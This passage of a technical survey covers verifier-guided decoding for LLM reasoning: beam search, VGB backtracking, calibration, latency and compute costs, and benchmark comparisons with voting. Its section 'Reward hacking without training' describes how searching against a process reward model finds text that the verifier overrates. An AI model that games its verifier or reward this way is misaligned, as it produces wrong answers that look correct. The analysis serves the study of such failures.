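|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 51.2% | 42.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | 65.4% | 59.7% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 75.1% | 71.3% | 71.4% |

The PRM helped all three generators, and perplexity helped none. The losses with perplexity suggest that it sometimes scores incorrect reasoning above correct reasoning, perhaps because fluent, predictable text isn't always correct. The results agree with the formula in direction, but they can't confirm its numbers, because Δ and σ aren't directly observable. The experiment also didn't reach the beam width at which widening further stops helping with a PRM. Each run with four chains took about a week of GPU time per subject.

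In the logs, the search sometimes chose between paths with nearly equal scores. In one biology problem, it dropped a correct path because a wrong one scored 0.009 higher. The top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of the 2,770 selections in that subject. Dalal and colleagues also list cases in which the wider search reached a wrong answer that scored higher than the single chain's correct answer. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because a search for high scores will usually find them whether or not the answer is right.

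Fadeeva and colleagues found that beam search got worse with larger budgets on subjects outside the verifier's training domain. The later discussion of simpler methods covers this comparison.

### Reward hacking without training

Verifiers also consistently overrate certain kinds of text, which is a more serious problem than random noise. When a model learns to produce such text during training, researchers call it reward hacking. The same exploitation can happen at inference time without any change to the generator, because a search keeps whatever scores well and will eventually find text that the verifier overrates. Fadeeva and colleagues warn that a system can exploit a PRM in this way if it optimises too aggressively against the scores.

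Suppose one proposed step in 1,000 is a confident restatement of the problem that the verifier wrongly scores at 0.999, above any real progress. A single 20-step chain will contain such a step about 2% of the time. With five candidates per step, the search scores 100 proposals, and the chance that at least one is a faulty restatement is about 10%. With 16 candidates per step, it is about 27%. A rule that picks the highest score will choose the restatement whenever one appears. Scoring the step again doesn't help, because the verifier makes the same error each time.

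An average measure of accuracy can miss this completely. Iyengar proves that when a system always submits the highest-scoring of many candidates, its success rate depends only on how often the very highest scores belong to right answers. In one test, a combined score from many weak verifiers reached 86 to 93% on competition mathematics, compared with 81% when judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, the same combined score reached about 43%, compared with 46 to 49% from a single judge call. The cause may not have been reward hacking, but the result shows that a selector that does well in one subject can do badly in another.

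The classic evidence comes from 2023 best-of-N experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, cited by Dalal and colleagues. Selecting the best of N outputs with an imperfect reward model lowered true quality once N passed a certain point. Beam search repeats that selection at every step, so a long chain has many more opportunities for selection errors.

Using fewer candidates or a lower trust exponent κ reduces the pressure on the verifier, but also weakens its guidance when its scores are right. A developer can also read the highest-scoring wrong steps from a trial run, where a systematic fault would show up. Adding judges helps only if they don't share the fault, and the mathematics judges above often did. An exact check on the final answer, where one exists, at least keeps a bad chain from being submitted.

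### How small errors add up

Sampling in proportion to the scores doesn't always pick the most overrated candidate, but small errors can still build up along the chain. In the earlier *a*/*b*/*c* example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a verifier that overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10% makes the sampler write *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

Each score is only 10% too high, however long the string is, but the errors compound because the sampler uses a new inflated score for every letter. Compared with a string of only b's, a string of only a's becomes 1.1 times too likely after one letter, 6.7 times after 20 and almost 14,000 times after 100. The effect is smaller for typical strings, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between the sampler's distribution and the correct one grows at least as fast as the scoring error times the square root of the length, until the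 two distributions barely overlap.

Their other example is closer to what happens in reasoning. The generator writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the aim is to raise the share of 1s to 73%. The verifier's scores are exact but arrive one step late. When the sampler chooses a digit, all the candidates have the same score, because the verifier is still scoring the previous digit. The sampler therefore writes 50% 1s, as it would without a verifier.

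A verifier of mathematical reasoning could easily have this delay. It might accept a misreading of the problem and give a low score only to the absurd result that follows. A system that only moves forward can't use that low score to go back and correct the misreading.

### Going back at random

Rohatgi and colleagues address this with VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), an algorithm that can delete the latest step as well as add one.

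1. Start with an empty chain.
2. Give each possible next step a weight, equal to the generator's probability of writing it times the verifier's score for the longer prefix.
3. Give deletion of the latest step a weight too, equal to the verifier's score for the current prefix.
4. With probability one half, do nothing. Otherwise choose one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.
5. After a fixed number of moves, return the chain if it is complete. If it isn't, run the procedure again.

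A higher score for the current prefix makes deletion more likely, which cancels the verifier's errors. If the verifier overrates a prefix by 10%, the weights for entering it and for backing out of it are both 10% larger. In the long run the two effects balance, so how often the system lands on each complete chain depends only on the generator's probabilities and the scores of complete chains.

Late information also becomes useful, because decoding can delete an earlier step. Suppose a prefix scores 0.6, but every possible next step lowers the score to 0.2. The weights for moving forward add up to 0.2 and the weight for deletion is 0.6, so the next move is a deletion three times out of four.

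When every score is the true value of its prefix, the forward weights add up to exactly the current score, because a prefix's value is the average value of its possible continuations. The system therefore goes backward as often as forward. Such a walk takes on the order of T² moves to get T steps from its start, which is why the method is slow.

The main theorem assumes that each score is within some factor c of the true prefix value and that the system can check complete chains exactly. The output can then come as close as desired to the correct distribution, however long the chain. The bound on the number of moves grows with T², where T is the number of steps in the chain, and with c⁴, so scores that are off by a factor of 2 multiply it by 16. Since the walk may stop at an incomplete chain, the system may have to run it about T times, which raises the total to roughly T³ moves. A known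 modification reduces this to T². Ignoring constants, a 20-step chain takes 400 moves at the quadratic rate and 8,000 at the cubic one, compared with 20 for a system that only moves forward.

Someone solving a new mathematics problem usually has no exact check of the final answer. For that case, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result, which also limits the average error instead of the error in every score. It guarantees only that most of the chains that should appear will have at least a certain fraction of their correct probability, and that fraction can be very small. With 20 steps, scores off by about 10% on average, and one chain in ten exempt from the guarantee, a chain can be over 11,000 times less likely than it should be. The bound on running time grows with T⁵. Bounds like these are often pessimistic, but they give a developer little help with planning.

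The experiments are small, and none involves solving a problem through written reasoning. On the a/b/c task with a trained verifier, VGB's output was closer to the correct distribution than forward sampling's, and the gap grew with length. VGB also combined accuracy and variety well when completing strings of 32 brackets so that every bracket had a partner. In another experiment, it used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to write test cases for a simple Python function. The lengths of these test cases matched the correct distribution better than those from forward sampling (an error of 70 against 92), but the mix of data types and the number of distinct test cases were about the same. For speed, these experiments stopped at the first complete chain, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

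Two later papers extend the method to other kinds of generators. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that fill in words in any order, so the system can blank out a doubtful word anywhere in the text. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts it to continuous data and tests it on points in a plane. When the researchers made the verifier worse, the method needed more backward moves but reached similar accuracy, whereas the results of sequential Monte Carlo stayed distorted.

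### Testing a verifier before using it

The usual public test for a mathematics verifier is ProcessBench, the first-error benchmark introduced earlier. Its F1 score is useful for screening verifiers, but it combines accuracy on flawed and error-free solutions into one number, which isn't enough to tell whether a verifier meets the break-even conditions.

Two hypothetical verifiers have nearly identical F1 scores on ten-step solutions that either contain no errors or go wrong at step five. The last two columns give the success rate over 20 steps for a generator with ε = 0.05.

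| | α | δ | F1 | Rejected right steps are lost | Rejected steps are resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 3% | 20% | 72 | 46% | 81% |
| Verifier B | 0.5% | 42% | 71 | 59% | 64% |

Verifier B is better if a false alarm can ruin a chain, and verifier A is clearly better if the system can try again. A developer should therefore measure α and δ separately, at the threshold the system will use.

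Measuring δ takes many labels because wrong steps are rare. Estimating a δ near 30% with a standard error of 5 points takes about 84 wrong steps. If the generator makes a mistake on 5% of steps, finding that many requires labeling roughly 1,700 steps. Labeling chains known to have failed finds wrong steps faster, but α should be estimated from ordinary chains.

#### Calibration

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80% of the steps it scores at 0.8 are right. For a verifier of prefix value, about 80% of continuations from prefixes scored at 0.8 should reach the right answer. Calibration matters a great deal for accept-or-resample, which uses the score as the probability of accepting a step, but hardly matters for a rule that picks the highest-scoring candidate, since that depends only on the order of the scores. If accept-or-resample uses a verifier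 that gives right steps 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.3, acceptance multiplies the odds that a step is right by 3. If the verifier gives wrong steps 0.6 instead, the factor is only 1.5.

A developer can check calibration by grouping steps or prefixes by score and comparing each group's average score with the share that turned out right. With 200 labelled steps in a group, the standard error of that share is about 3 percentage points. Early and late steps need separate checks because PRM scores tend to be less informative early in a chain. Fadeeva and colleagues note that learned verifiers can be miscalibrated and can overestimate unfinished solutions.

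When the true value is low, a small absolute error can be a large relative error. If the verifier reports 10% when the true value is 1%, it is off by only 9 points but is ten times too high, and methods such as VGB are sensitive to the ratio between the reported and true values. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even very small absolute errors can make a verifier useless when right answers are rare.

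A verifier can also score well overall but be poor at choosing between candidates. If it gives high scores to every step of an easy problem and low scores to every step of a hard one, it will look accurate on a mixed test set, yet it can't distinguish between two candidates for the same step. In Iyengar's measurements with the software agent, a random correct fix outscored a random incorrect one 79% of the time across all tasks, but 75% of the time within a single task. Guidance during decoding always compares continuations of particular prefixes, so the test should too.

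#### The generator's own mistakes

A verifier's error rate measured on one generator may not hold for another. Iyengar checked 17 models on Python programming tasks that come with a short set of tests, and used a much larger set to determine which programs were correct. The short tests were passed by 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, so upgrading the generator can make the verifier miss a larger share of them without anyone noticing.

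If a verifier outputs a score, setting a separate threshold for each generator may keep a larger generator's wrong answers from passing more often. Iyengar compared two generators, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger generator's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. When each generator had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger generator's wrong answers passed more often with only 9, about what chance would produce. This adjustment isn't possible when the verifier is a fixed set of tests, which has no threshold.

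The work of Balcan and colleagues suggests training a verifier on prefixes that the closed loop produces, and the test data should include such prefixes too. A sample of the generator's ordinary output may contain very few of the unusual prefixes that lead to the answer on a hard problem. If these make up one prefix in 1,000, the verifier could misjudge all of them and lose at most 0.1 percentage points of average accuracy. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in such cases a low average error on the generator's own text isn't enough for any decoding method to succeed. Adding prefixes cut from correct solutions to hard problems helps the test data cover these rare cases.

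#### A trial run

A small trial of the complete system can reveal problems that don't show up when its parts are measured separately. Dalal and colleagues suggest comparing a beam of two chains with a single chain on a few labelled problems. If two chains do no better, a wider beam is unlikely to be worth the extra computation. They also suggest looking at the gap between the top two scores, which requires no labels. If the gap is usually tiny, the verifier is choosing almost at random, but a large gap doesn't prove that it is choosing well.

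Iyengar's method uses a labelled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task, to choose the generator, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. On new tasks, the chosen settings came within 0.8 points of the best available ones, even when the predicted success rates were off by several points. This is because an error that affects all the options equally doesn't change which one is best. Treating correlated mistakes as independent made the gap from the best settings 1.2 to 4.8 times as large.

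## Latency and compute

Latency is how long one user waits for an answer. Compute is the total work the hardware does, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). As a rule of thumb, a model needs two FLOPs per parameter for each token it processes, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion FLOPs per token. Closed-loop decoding usually raises both latency and compute, but by very different amounts depending on the design. Work that runs in parallel adds compute but little latency.

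### A worked example

These figures are illustrative. A generator writes 20 steps of 100 tokens at 50 tokens a second, so an unguided chain takes 40 seconds.

| Design | Wait | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 40 s | 2,000 |
| Verifier that outputs a score (0.1 s per check) | 42 s | 2,000 |
| Verifier that writes 300 tokens per check | 160 s | 8,000 |
| Five candidates in parallel, with scores | About 42 s | 10,000 |

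The scoring verifier is fast because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once but must generate new tokens one at a time. Writing a 300-token check takes 6 seconds, three times as long as writing the step it judges. Generating five candidates in parallel takes about as long as generating one but requires five times as much computation.

*Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) measures generation time and scoring time separately on one graphics processor (GPU), with the models already in memory. In a busy service, users also wait for hardware to become free.

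### Reading the same text again

For each token it processes, a language model computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. The system stores them in a cache, so the generator doesn't have to reprocess the whole prefix for every new token.

A separate verifier can't normally use the generator's cache. If it keeps no cache of its own and checks a 2,000-token output every 100 tokens, it processes 100 tokens at the first check, 200 at the second and 2,000 at the last, or 21,000 in all. With its own cache, it processes each token once, for a total of 2,000.

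*KV-PRM* (Kuang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids rereading the text by using a slightly modified copy of the generator as the verifier. The copy reads the generator's cache, processes one extra token and outputs a score. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a 4,096-token chain, a check took 4.6 milliseconds, compared with 172 milliseconds for a similar verifier that reread the text. The two verifiers were about equally accurate in most tests. The speedup would be smaller over a verifier that already has its own cache, since that verifier would read only the newest step.

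Sharing a cache also limits the choice of verifier, because the verifier needs the same architecture as the generator. An adapter that translated between model families lowered average accuracy by 2.1 to 4.6 points in search. Users of a closed model generally can't access its cache.

Deleting the latest step takes little compute because the system only has to drop the end of the cache. Changing earlier text takes more because every later cache entry depends on it. In Guided Verifier, for example, each new comment replaces the previous one, so the generator has to reprocess the step it wrote after the old comment.

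### Rejected steps

Accept-or-resample proposes one step at a time, so every rejection adds the time to write another. With the 13% rejection rate from the previous section, each accepted step takes 1.15 attempts on average, and the 40-second chain takes 46 seconds before any checking time. In the 7^100 example with a trust exponent of 10, only 11% of proposals pass. With a limit of five proposals per step, the system writes four on average, which would lengthen the chain to 160 seconds.

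Fadeeva and colleagues report token counts that show the same effect. An unguided chain took 587 tokens, while their method with a trust exponent of 5 used 13,839 tokens for five chains, or about 2,770 per chain. Even if all five chains ran in parallel, a user would wait nearly five times as long as for one unguided chain.

A system can shorten this wait by generating all five proposals at once and checking them in order. The selection probabilities stay the same, but the system wastes work whenever an early proposal passes. This would waste little work on OlympiadBench, because 74% of steps at this setting used all five proposals anyway.

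### Serving many users

For every token, a GPU has to move the model's parameters from memory to its processors. If it handles several chains in one batch, it can use each transfer for all of them, so parallel candidates add little latency at first.

*From Bits to Rounds* (2025) measured how long a model takes to process several candidates in one pass. The model fills in text in parallel instead of writing from left to right, so the timings are only an analogy for left-to-right models. Processing up to four candidates took about as long as processing one. Beyond four, each extra candidate added roughly 0.005 seconds to the pass, while a separate pass took over 0.02 seconds.

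This spare capacity disappears when other users need it. If a GPU can handle 60 chains before slowing down, it can serve 60 users with one chain each, but only 12 with five candidate chains each. Checks also make batches harder to fill, because chains pause at different times, leaving gaps the server has to fill with other work. The verifier takes up memory too, on the same GPU or on another. When Sun and colleagues trained their generator, they ran the verifier as a separate service on 4 of their 20 GPUs.

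Memory also limits the batch size. Kuang and colleagues' shared cache reduced the extra memory per check by a factor of up to 34, which leaves room for more simultaneous checks.

### Checking only the opening

A system that samples many chains can check them once, near the start, and abandon the weakest. Liao and colleagues generated the first 512 tokens of 64 chains per problem, scored them with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, and completed only the best 16. They used the most common answer among those 16 as the final answer.

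Across four generators, using the verifier to choose which 16 of 64 chains to finish took 28 to 29% of the tokens needed to finish all 64. Average accuracy changed by −0.1 to +1.1 points. Most of the saving comes from finishing fewer chains, since generating 16 chains without selection would use 25% of the tokens.

The token count excludes the tokens the verifier processes. For Qwen3-8B on one set of competition problems, including them would raise the count from about 28% to 32% of the original. A larger verifier made little difference to accuracy. Openings of 256 tokens worked less well, probably because they contained too little reasoning to judge.

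Early pruning saves compute, but it doesn't shorten the wait if all the chains run in parallel, because the surviving chains take as long as before. It also avoids a length limit, since many open process reward models accept only about 4,000 tokens, while reasoning models may generate 32,000.

### Checking less often

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, vary the number of steps between checks in beam search. After each check, the generator extends only the surviving chains, without alternatives, until the next check is due. It then writes several candidates for one step, and the verifier scores them. With four candidates and a 20-step solution, the work for each place in the beam is:

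| Steps between checks | Steps generated | Candidates scored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 |
| 4 | 35 | 20 |

Most of the saving therefore comes from generating fewer alternatives. On 500 competition problems with 64 samples each, ordinary beam search reached 87.0% accuracy. The new method, using the longest interval that had not lowered accuracy on a separate set of 250 problems, reached 88.6% with 46% of beam search's compute. With 256 samples per problem, beam search reached 88.8%, and the new method reached 90.4% with 59% of the compute.

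Checking less often can work partly because adjacent scores are often redundant. In over half of cases, the score changed by less than 1% of its range across two steps. With a large budget, a 7-billion-parameter verifier used every second step also did better than a 1.5-billion-parameter one used at every step.

The best interval between checks depended on the generator. The strongest generator, trained for mathematics, did best with a check every three steps, while a weaker general-purpose model did best with one at every step on the same problems. More frequent checks also worked better on the harder problems in this set. But on AIME, which is harder still, longer intervals tended to work better at medium and large budgets, perhaps because the verifier's scores were less reliable.

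*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also concludes, from a theoretical model, that harder problems need finer checks. But it predicts that more compute should favour finer checks, whereas Chen and colleagues found that more compute made longer intervals more competitive. The theory assumes that finer checks are more accurate. Chen and colleagues suspect that they may sometimes be less accurate, because a line break can split a thought and leave the verifier only a fragment to judge.

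The compute figures understate the verifier's share because they count each check as if the verifier processed a single token, when even a verifier with a cache has to read all the new text. This reading is fast, so it adds little to waiting time.

### Smaller verifiers

Fadeeva and colleagues estimate that, in their main setup, a 1.5-billion-parameter generator guided by large verifiers uses 265 trillion FLOPs per problem, about 84% of them for verification. With two small probes that read the generator's activations, the estimate falls to 35 trillion, partly because the generator writes fewer tokens.

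The first figure is optimistic because it assumes that two 7-billion-parameter verifiers share most of their layers and computation. The actual implementation ran them separately, which would take about 430 trillion FLOPs by the same formula. The probes gave less useful guidance on commonsense questions than on mathematics and logic, so using them to save compute can reduce accuracy.

### Checking only doubtful steps

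A system can also call a slow verifier only when the generator seems uncertain. With a 5% step error rate, a 30% miss rate and no false rejections, checking all 20 steps raises the chance of a flawless chain from 36% to 74%, as calculated earlier. Checking a random 30% of steps raises it to 45%. Checking the 30% where the generator seems least certain raises it to 60% if those steps contain 70% of the errors. At 6 seconds per check, checking 30% of the steps adds 36 seconds instead of 120.

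The benefit depends on how well the uncertainty signal finds errors. The generator's stated confidence is a poor signal because in earlier tests it was little better than guessing at locating wrong steps. Ni and colleagues' probes did much better, so a reasonable design would run a probe on every step and call a larger verifier only when the probe's score is low.

### Drafting steps with a small model

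*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses low scores to call a larger generator instead of a larger verifier:

1. A small model drafts the next step.
2. A process reward model scores it.
3. If the score is at least 0.7, the system keeps the step.
4. Otherwise, a large model writes a replacement, which the system keeps without another check.

Ordinary speculative decoding also starts with drafts from a small model, but it accepts tokens by a rule that preserves the large model's probabilities. The reward-guided version can keep a good step that the large model would rarely generate.

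A 7-billion-parameter drafter paired with a 72-billion-parameter large model scored 88.0% on 500 competition problems, compared with 85.6% for the large model alone, and used about 4.4 times fewer FLOPs. The paper counts each check as roughly one generated token. If the 7-billion-parameter verifier instead processes every drafted token once, the reduction in FLOPs falls to roughly threefold. At the 0.7 threshold, the method had a higher average over six benchmarks than the large model in seven of eight model combinations. The exception was a general-purpose pair from the Qwen2.5 family, which averaged 59.4% compared with the large model's 59.9%, but reached 61.8% with a smaller verifier.

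Less compute doesn't guarantee a shorter wait, because a rejected draft delays the large model's step. Suppose the small model writes 150 tokens a second and the large one 50. Writing and checking a 100-token draft takes about 0.77 seconds, and if the draft is rejected, the large model takes 2 more seconds to write a replacement. The system is faster than the large model alone if it rejects fewer than about 62% of drafts. At a 20% rejection rate, the 20-step chain takes 23 seconds instead of 40, plus the time the large model needs to read the accepted drafts.

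In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) combine small-model drafts with a probabilistic form of best-of-N. They report higher accuracy than reward-guided speculative decoding and a reduction of up to 28% in end-to-end latency.

### Checking while the generator keeps writing

The generator can keep writing while a check runs, as in Bhat and colleagues' *interwhen*, but it may have to discard the extra text.

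Letting the generator continue while the verifier checks earlier steps saves at most 2 seconds with a scoring verifier in the worked example. It saves much more with a verifier that takes 6 seconds per step. At a 13% rejection rate, a system that waits for every verdict makes about 23 attempts of 8 seconds each, which takes 184 seconds. If the generator continues instead, it writes three more steps before each verdict arrives, so a rejection wastes 8 seconds of writing, including the rejected step. With three rejections on average and a final 6-second check, the total is about 70 seconds.

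This requires the system to run three checks at once and generate about 12 steps that it later discards. The method also works better for accept-or-reject decisions than for choosing among several candidates, because the generator can't continue from the chosen step until the choice has been made.

### The cost of a conversation

Written feedback from a verifier takes time to generate, and the number of exchanges can grow. With the trained verifier, Guided Verifier usually finished in two or three turns. The untrained verifier often got into long, circular exchanges with the generator and failed to end them. Training the verifier therefore reduced latency and compute during decoding, as well as improving the feedback.

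Removing the verifier's earlier comments from its context also saved tokens. Late in training, the verifier wrote an average of 327 tokens, compared with 391 when the comments were kept. At 50 tokens a second, writing 327 tokens takes 6.5 seconds. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the dialogue still uses more tokens than the generator working alone.

### How often to check under a time limit

Frequent checks take time, but with infrequent ones the system has to redo more work after an error. Suppose the system checks every g steps and, if it finds an error, returns to the last check and rewrites the whole block. Let s be the time to write a step, c the time for a check and ε the step error rate. A block is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)^g, so with a perfect verifier the average time for T steps is

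(T/g) × (gs + c) / (1 − ε)^g

For the worked example, with s = 2 seconds and ε = 0.05, the average times are:

| Steps between checks | Scoring verifier (0.1 s) | Writing verifier (6 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 s | 168 s |
| 2 | 45 s | 111 s |
| 4 | 50 s | 86 s |
| 5 | 52 s | 83 s |
| 10 | 67 s | 87 s |
| 20 | 112 s | 128 s |

Latency is lowest when the interval between checks is roughly √(c / (s × ε)), which gives 1 step for the scoring verifier and about 8 for the writing verifier. The exact optimum for the writing verifier is closer to 6, but any interval from 4 to 10 steps gives about the same latency. Fewer checks are needed when the generator is more reliable or the verifier is slower.

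With a limit of 60 seconds, the scoring verifier can check every step and still leave about 16 seconds for unlucky runs. The writing verifier exceeds the limit at every interval in the table. A single check after step 5 would fit, because the check takes 6 seconds and rewriting five steps takes 10, bringing the total to 56 seconds. The system would have to accept the rewritten steps without a second check. Checking early is a sensible use of the time, since Jia and Mu found that errors planted early spread more often, and early pruning worked with openings close to 500 tokens long.

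A developer should measure s and c on the real hardware, with the expected number of users and prefixes of realistic length. The formula then gives a starting interval. Chen and colleagues' procedure can refine it by testing several intervals on problems with known answers, separately for easy and hard ones, and keeping the most accurate interval that fits the limit. In use, the system also needs a rule for chains that run late, such as skipping the remaining checks once only enough time remains to finish writing.

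## Comparing closed-loop decoding with simpler methods

Closed-loop decoding can raise accuracy and still be a poor use of compute, because using the same compute to sample more independent chains and vote among them might raise accuracy more. Studies comparing the two methods disagree about which is better, largely because they hold different factors constant.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of closed-loop decoding with simpler methods uses the same generator for both, since a better model can easily improve results more than a better decoding method. It also has to count the verifier's compute as part of the closed loop's total. The baselines need to be stronger than a single chain, because most methods that use extra compute beat one.

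Self-consistency and best-of-N are two of these simpler methods. A third is verifier-weighted voting, which adds up the verifier's scores for all the chains that end in the same answer. If three chains for the pens problem end in 62, 66 and 66, with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, a plain vote returns 66, but the weighted vote returns 62 because 0.9 is more than the combined 0.6 for 66. Weighted voting can use the same verifier as a closed loop, so comparing the two shows what the loop gains by using the scores before the chain is finished.

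Uneven tuning can also bias the comparison. If researchers try four settings of a new method on the test problems and report the best, but run each rival once, part of the new method's lead may not carry over to other problems.

### Accuracy and compute on five benchmarks

In November 2026, Fadeeva and colleagues published a comparison that reports compute as well as accuracy. The generator was a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the verifier had 7 billion. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks: two of competition mathematics and one each of science, commonsense and logic questions. A TFLOP is a trillion floating-point operations.

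| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated | Estimated TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 47.9% | 587 | 2 |
| Self-consistency, 5 chains | 53.0% | 2,928 | 9 |
| Self-consistency, 25 chains | 56.2% | 14,778 | 45 |
| Weighted voting, 5 chains | 54.5% | 2,964 | 52 |
| Weighted voting, 25 chains | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253 |
| Step-scored beam search | 46.0% | 19,837 | 339 |
| Value-scored beam search with a vote | 60.7% | 12,639 | 217 |
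| Sequential Monte Carlo | 57.5% | 15,045 | 288 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, κ = 5 | 61.9% | 13,839 | 265 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, κ = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290 |

At two FLOPs per parameter, a token takes 3 billion FLOPs when only the generator processes it and 17 billion when the verifier processes it too. With 25 chains, self-consistency and weighted voting generate almost the same number of tokens, but weighted voting uses 5.7 times the compute.

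Counting only generated tokens therefore makes any method with a large verifier look more efficient than it is. Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency at κ = 10 and self-consistency with 25 chains both generate about 15,000 tokens, and the guided method is 6.9 points more accurate. But it uses 6.5 times the compute, or about 10.6 times with the two separate verifiers the researchers ran. At small budgets, this verifier isn't worth its compute. Plain voting over 25 chains reached 56.2% with 45 TFLOPs, while weighted voting over five chains reached 54.5% with 52 TFLOPs.

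Step-scored beam search used the most compute and did worse overall than a single chain. It raised accuracy in mathematics, from 70.6% to 77.4% on MATH and from 33.6% to 38.5% on OlympiadBench. The losses came from the other three benchmarks, which are outside the verifier's training domain. On science questions, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 44.8%.

Beam search sometimes lost accuracy when given a larger budget. In a side experiment with 100 problems per benchmark, Fadeeva and colleagues increased the number of chains and the number of candidates per step together, from one to eight. Beam search stayed competitive on MATH, but on OlympiadBench it began to lose accuracy at around five chains with five candidates each. On science questions, the step-scored version began to lose accuracy at around three chains with three candidates each. Methods that sample in proportion to the scores were more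 stable.

### How large the lead is

The table's compute and token columns cover only MATH problems, while its accuracy column averages all five benchmarks. On MATH, weighted voting scored 80.5% with 253 TFLOPs, and Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency at κ = 5 scored 81.2% with 265 TFLOPs. Most of the guided method's average lead comes from the other benchmarks, where it probably used more compute than the table shows because it rejected more proposals.

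The weighted vote in the table scores each chain by multiplying its step scores. When Fadeeva and colleagues used the lowest step score instead, weighted voting rose from 59.4% to 61.1%, which cuts the guided method's lead from 3.7 points to 2.0. Much of the gain came from the logic benchmark, which has only 100 problems. The guided method's 63.1% is also the highest of the scores from four κ settings on the test problems.

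The compute for one problem at κ = 10 would generate about 160 unguided chains, but the main results cover voting over at most 25 chains and the side experiment at most 64. Going from one chain to five added 5.1 points, and going from five to 25 added 3.2. If the gain from each fivefold increase keeps shrinking, 125 chains would score below 59.4%. Voting's accuracy is also limited because, even with unlimited chains, it returns the generator's most common answer, which is sometimes wrong. The guided method would therefore probably stay ahead of plain voting with this generator.

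One of the paper's examples shows where that lead can come from. A hexagon with its corners on a circle of radius 5 has four sides of length 6, and the task is to find the length of the other two, which are equal. All the sampled chains were wrong, so weighted voting could not select a correct one. One chain assumed that the four known sides span half the circle. The verifier scored that step only 0.179, but by then the chain was finished. With guidance during decoding, the generator worked out the angle for each known side and reached the correct answer, 14/5.

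How much guidance improves on weighted voting depends on the generator. With Llama 3.2 3B, guidance at κ = 5 reached 63.0% accuracy, compared with 55.3% for weighted voting over 25 chains, but used 2.4 times as much compute. With Gemma3 4B, the two methods had about the same accuracy (70.3% and 70.2%) and used about the same compute.

The comparison changed when two small probes on the 1.5-billion-parameter generator's activations replaced the large verifiers. Guidance at κ = 20 then scored slightly higher than plain voting over 25 chains (56.2% versus 55.5%) and used less compute (about 36 TFLOPs versus 48). The other three κ settings scored lower than voting, between 53.7% and 55.0%.

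Training the value estimate takes additional computation. The researchers sampled three chains for each of 10,828 questions and ten continuations from every intermediate step, for a total of more than 2 million continuations. Each new generator requires a new set of continuations, while plain voting doesn't require any training data.

### Twenty-three mathematics benchmarks

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several guided search methods with best-of-8 on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The conditions should have suited guided search, because the generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, was paired with the matching 7-billion-parameter process reward model as verifier.

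| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 chains | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best-of-8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search, 4 chains with 6 candidates each | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |

Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly picks a promising prefix, completes a chain from it, and uses the finished chain's score to update its estimates for every prefix along the way. In this test, it generated almost 11 times as many tokens as best-of-8.

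No search method beat best-of-8. Beam search scored 0.8 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several benchmarks are tiny, with as few as 14 problems, yet each counts equally in the average. The result for tree search depends heavily on one benchmark, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, on which it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that benchmark, tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%, a gain of only 0.4 points for 11 times the tokens.

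At least one of the eight chains was right on 79.8% of problems, so the generator often produced correct solutions that the verifier failed to pick. Trying more candidates didn't help either. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that keeps sampling next steps until the expected improvement in the best score falls below a set threshold. It reached at most 71.4%, significantly below best-of-8, though the strategy would be good if the scores were accurate.

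The researchers blame the scores that the verifier gives to unfinished chains. The correlation between the verifier's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a chain, but only 0.37 ten steps before the end. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because the outcome is still partly undecided at the earlier point, and even a perfect estimate of prefix value would predict it less well. Even so, beam search has to discard prefixes while the scores are still poor predictors of correctness, whereas best-of-N waits until they are most predictive.

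This study also suggests using the larger model as the generator, an option the five-benchmark comparison left out. On MATH, a majority vote over eight chains from the 7-billion-parameter model was right 87.0% of the time, which would take roughly 67 TFLOPs if the chains were about 600 tokens long. The 1.5-billion-parameter model guided by 7-billion-parameter verifiers scored about 81% with four times as much compute. The two studies used different sampling settings, so the gap is only approximate. Developers deciding what to build can change the generator, even though a comparison of decoding methods should keep it fixed.

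### Guided search at larger budgets

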